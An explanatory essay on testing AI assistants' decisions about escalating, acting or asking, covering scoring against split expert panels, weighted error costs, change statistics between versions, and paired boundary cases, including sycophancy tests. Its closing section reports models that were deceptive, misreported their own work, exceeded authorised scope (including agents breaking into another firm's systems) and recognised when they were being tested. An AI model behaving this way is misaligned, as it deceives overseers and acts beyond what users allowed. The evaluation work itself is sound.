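Qualified people will disagree about the right course for many decisions. Each expert should choose independently and write down a reason before any discussion. The team should keep every vote, because a single agreed label would hide whether the experts were unanimous or split three to two.

The next step depends on why the experts disagreed. If they assumed different facts, the case should include the missing fact. If they read a company rule differently, the rule's owner should clarify it, since the assistant can't be expected to follow a rule that staff interpret in two ways. Some disagreement will remain because people weigh the risks differently.

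One way to score the remaining cases is to give the assistant the share of experts who chose the same course. Suppose five experts label 100 cases. They are unanimous on 70, split four to one on 20 and split three to two on ten. The highest possible score is then

70 + (20 × 0.8) + (10 × 0.6) = 92.

A version that scores 88 is four points below the maximum. An average expert on this panel would score 86 against the other four, so that version agrees with the panel slightly more than the experts agree with one another.

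An answer that agrees with most of a panel can still be wrong. The one dissenter on a kettle case may be the only electrical engineer among the five, so the record should include each expert's field. Share scoring also gives little credit for choosing well on a close case. It is simpler to compute the pass rate from cases with near-unanimous labels and report the contested ones separately, accepting any course that at least two experts chose.

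### Two versions with the same pass rate

A pass rate counts every wrong decision equally. Suppose a suite has 100 cases, and the assistant should pass half of them to a person and handle the other half itself. An update leaves the pass rate at 88% but changes the errors:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Cases passed | 88 | 88 |
| Needless escalations | 10 | 3 |
| Missed escalations | 2 | 9 |
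| Total cost if every error costs 1 | 12 | 12 |
| Total cost if a miss costs 10 | 30 | 93 |

If a missed escalation is ten times as bad as a needless one, the weighted error total has tripled. The old version is better on this suite whenever a miss is worse than a needless escalation, so the team can rank the two without an exact ratio. But it needs one to judge a third version with two needless escalations and six misses. That version passes 92 cases, but it is worse than the old one if a miss is more than twice as bad as a needless escalation.

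The suite's mix of cases also affects the totals. Half of the suite's cases need a person, but in live use the share may be far smaller. If only 20 of every 1,000 live requests need one, and the error rates carry over from the suite, the expected results are:

| Per 1,000 live requests | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Needless escalations | 196 | 59 |
| Missed escalations | 0.8 | 3.6 |
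| Total cost if a miss costs 10 | 204 | 95 |
| Total cost if a miss costs 100 | 276 | 419 |

If a miss is ten times as harmful as a needless escalation, the new version now does less total harm. The old version is better only if a miss is more than about 49 times as harmful, which may be true of an overheating kettle but not of a late refund. Because the total harm on a balanced suite is a poor guide to the harm in service, a team should report the two error rates separately and weight them by how often each situation arises in the product.

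The same figures suggest what went wrong. The old version made 96% of the necessary escalations and needlessly escalated 20% of the other cases. For the new version, the shares are 82% and 6%. Signal detection theory, which studies how well people or instruments distinguish two kinds of event, combines such shares into one measure:

*d*′ = *z*(share of needed escalations made) − *z*(share of needless escalations),

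where *z* converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. The result is about 2.6 for the old version and 2.5 for the new one. The new version is almost as good at distinguishing the cases, but it demands stronger grounds before it escalates. A clearer instruction about when to escalate may therefore be enough to repair it. If *d*′ had fallen sharply, the same instruction would only have exchanged misses for needless escalations.

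### Harms that should not have a price

A ratio of ten or 49 assumes that the two errors can share a unit. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, argue that some harms cannot. They propose a measure called risk-adjusted deployment efficiency, which is the value of correctly completed requests minus what the system costs:

*U* − *λ*(*C*ₘ + *C*ᵣ + *C*ₕ + Σ *pₖLₖ*).

Here *U* is the value delivered per request, and the three *C* terms are the costs of running the model, retries and human review. For each type of failure *k*, *pₖ* is its probability and *Lₖ* is the damage it does. The factor *λ* converts costs into the same unit as *U*.

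The sum includes only failures with a defensible price, such as a refund issued in error or wasted staff time. It excludes severe harms, such as a dangerous clinical error or a leak of sensitive data. For each of these, the operator sets a maximum probability and rejects any system that exceeds it, however cheap or useful the system is.

A small suite cannot show that a system stays within such a limit. Suppose the shop will tolerate at most 5% missed escalations on safety complaints. The old version missed two of 50, or 4%, but this result is compatible with a true rate from 0.5% to nearly 14%. The shop would need to see about 60 such cases with no misses to be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%, and about 300 for a limit of 1%.

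Abbas and colleagues want *Lₖ* to include harm to users and third parties as well as the operator's own losses. Otherwise a system can look efficient because the people it harms are cheap to compensate. They also want each limit on severe harm to hold for every affected group, since the average rate can be low even when one group's rate is much higher. These choices determine most of the result, and the operator has an interest in setting them leniently, so they would not leave them to the operator alone. Their paper is conceptual, and they did not test any of this on a real system.

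In practice, staff can also handle only so many needless escalations. The old version would needlessly send 196 of every 1,000 customers to staff. Overloaded reviewers may start approving cases without reading them properly, and then the escalations that matter lose their value. Abbas and colleagues therefore include the rate of human review and the time to resolve a case in the minimum set of figures they want every operator to report.

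### Counting changed decisions

The same paper defines a statistic for updates. It is the probability that two consecutive versions choose different outcomes for the same request:

*D* = Pr[*gₜ*(*x*) ≠ *gₜ*₊₁(*x*)],

where *gₜ*(*x*) is the outcome that version *t* chooses for request *x*, such as answering, abstaining, escalating or authorising an action. A team estimates *D* by running both versions on its regression set and counting the requests on which they differ.

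In the shop's example, the old version escalated 58 cases and the new one 44. If the new version escalated no case that the old one handled itself, the comparison is:

| | New version escalates | New version does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version escalates** | 44 | 14 |
| **Old version does not** | 0 | 42 |

*D* is 14%, although the pass rate has not changed. Seven of the 14 changes removed needless escalations and seven created misses, so the paired test on passes and failures shows no difference. If the team applies that test to escalations instead, all 14 changes are from escalating to not escalating. The probability that all 14 would go the same way by chance, in either direction, is about 1 in 8,000.

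A team can compute *D* without correct labels, so it can use *D* on cases where the experts disagreed, which an ordinary pass rate can't include, and on live requests that nobody has labelled.

The statistic doesn't distinguish improvements from regressions, so Abbas and colleagues use it only to find requests that someone should inspect. It also misses any change in an answer's content if the type of outcome stays the same. It could have missed GPT-4o's update because praising a bad plan and criticising it both count as answering. A team worried about sycophancy would have to define agreeing and disagreeing with the user as separate outcomes.

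Noise between runs also raises *D*. If the same version decides ten of 100 cases as if by coin toss, two runs will differ on about five of them, and *D* will be about 5% without any update. The team should measure this noise first by comparing the old version with itself.

*D* also depends on which cases are tested. It is defined for requests as they occur in service, but a regression set may contain many borderline cases, on which versions differ more often. A *D* of 14% on such a set does not mean that 14% of customers will notice a change.

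### Pairs of cases on either side of a boundary

If missed escalations caused a fall in the score, some of the new cases should not call for escalation, for the same reason that attacks need harmless near-matches. Decision cases can be matched more closely, so that the two cases in a pair differ only in one decisive fact.

In the kettle example, that fact is the delivery date. The customer sends the same message in both cases. In one, the kettle arrived yesterday, so the assistant should explain that the smell is normal at first. In the other, it arrived two months ago, so the assistant should escalate. To pass both cases, the assistant has to look up the order and apply the manual.

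If a pair counts only when both answers are right, an assistant that always escalates passes half the cases in a suite built this way but none of the pairs. One that chooses at random whether to escalate also passes half the cases on average, and a quarter of the pairs. The pair score doesn't show which kind of error the assistant makes, so it should be reported alongside the two error rates.

To extend a suite after its scores fall, the team starts from a confirmed failure and identifies the fact that decided the right course of action. It then writes a second case that changes only that fact. The experts label both cases, mixed in with others, without knowing the intended answers. If they choose the same course for both, the edit did not change the right course of action, and the writer has to find a more decisive change.

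A longer series can show where a version draws the line. In this invented example, five experts and two versions of the assistant consider the same complaint at four different ages of the kettle:

| Time since delivery | Experts who would escalate, of 5 | Old version escalates, of 10 runs | New version escalates, of 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 week | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 weeks | 3 | 6 | 1 |
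| 2 months | 5 | 10 | 9 |

The two end cases, on which the experts agree, show almost no change. In the three-week case, the new version waits longer before it escalates. Clear cases alone would have given little warning of this shift. However, the series covers only one kettle, so the team would need several series on different products to establish that the shift is general.

A suite needs two kinds of paired prompts to test for sycophancy. In the first kind, the user proposes to open a café in both prompts, and only the finances differ. One user has a year's living costs in savings, and the other has one month's and plans to borrow the rest. The model should point out the danger to the user who plans to borrow and not invent a comparable one for the user with a year's savings, so a model that always praises or always criticizes will fail the pair.

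In the second design, the finances stay the same and the user's mood changes. One user is undecided, while the other has already quit their job and is thrilled. The model should assess the plan the same way for both, though its tone may differ. This design catches a model that judges well until the user shows which answer they want.

Some of these cases should be long conversations, because a model may hold its position for one reply and abandon it by the tenth. OpenAI admitted that it had not fully considered how users' interactions with ChatGPT develop over time. Kirgis and colleagues used 20-turn conversations in their retest of ChatGPT-5.

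### GPT-6.1 Astra and the limits of authorisation

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but tests of the model's decisions helped stop the release. On 28 September, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told the Wall Street Journal that the model had fallen short in alignment tests, which assess whether a system does what people intend. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the company confirmed the decision not to release it the same day.

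According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always accurately disclose what it had or had not done. It also had trouble with what OpenAI calls "scope authorization", pushing ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes trying to use outside tools or services when this could be unsafe. Decision-quality suites score this kind of choice between acting, asking and stopping.

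OpenAI had recently built a test of this kind, after its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July. It checks whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. Reuters does not identify the tests that GPT-6.1 failed or give any scores, so outsiders can't tell whether this test was among them or how large the decline was.

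The model had improved in another respect. In Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, Jain explained that GPT-6.1 showed less "laziness", meaning it was less inclined to give up when a task became difficult. She described the problem as finding "the right line between staying within scope, but also avoiding laziness". A suite that tested only persistence would have recorded progress, while an agent that stopped at every obstacle could pass a suite that tested only scope.

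Boundary pairs suit this problem well. Suppose an agent's login expires halfway through a task, and it finds an administrator's password in a file. In one case, the user has authorised the agent to use the administrator's account, so it should continue. In the other, the user has said nothing about the account, so it should ask. An agent passes the pair only if it checks what the user allowed.

The decision is consistent with OpenAI's 2025 promise to let behaviour such as deception block a launch, but the promise may not have been the reason. The company was also investigating a series of security incidents and had just paused training of its most capable models. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI planned to investigate what had caused the regression.

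OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). The system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes results similar to GPT-6 Astra's on most alignment tests, but the new model was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 partly because of a similar fault, so a decline in this area does not always stop a release. Without the scores or the thresholds, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much worse GPT-6.1 was.

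A model may also behave differently in deployment than it does in a test. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested. OpenAI supplements its constructed cases with simulations of real work. In one simulation, which used more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, OpenAI found about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour in GPT-6 Astra as in GPT-5.6 Sol.

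OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study that compared model behavior in tests and in production. Models with high rates of "metagaming" (roughly, adapting to what they think the evaluator wants) respected warnings more often in production than in comparable test cases, the opposite of what OpenAI had expected. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in production, so the suite could help compare versions even though its failure rates did not match those in production.
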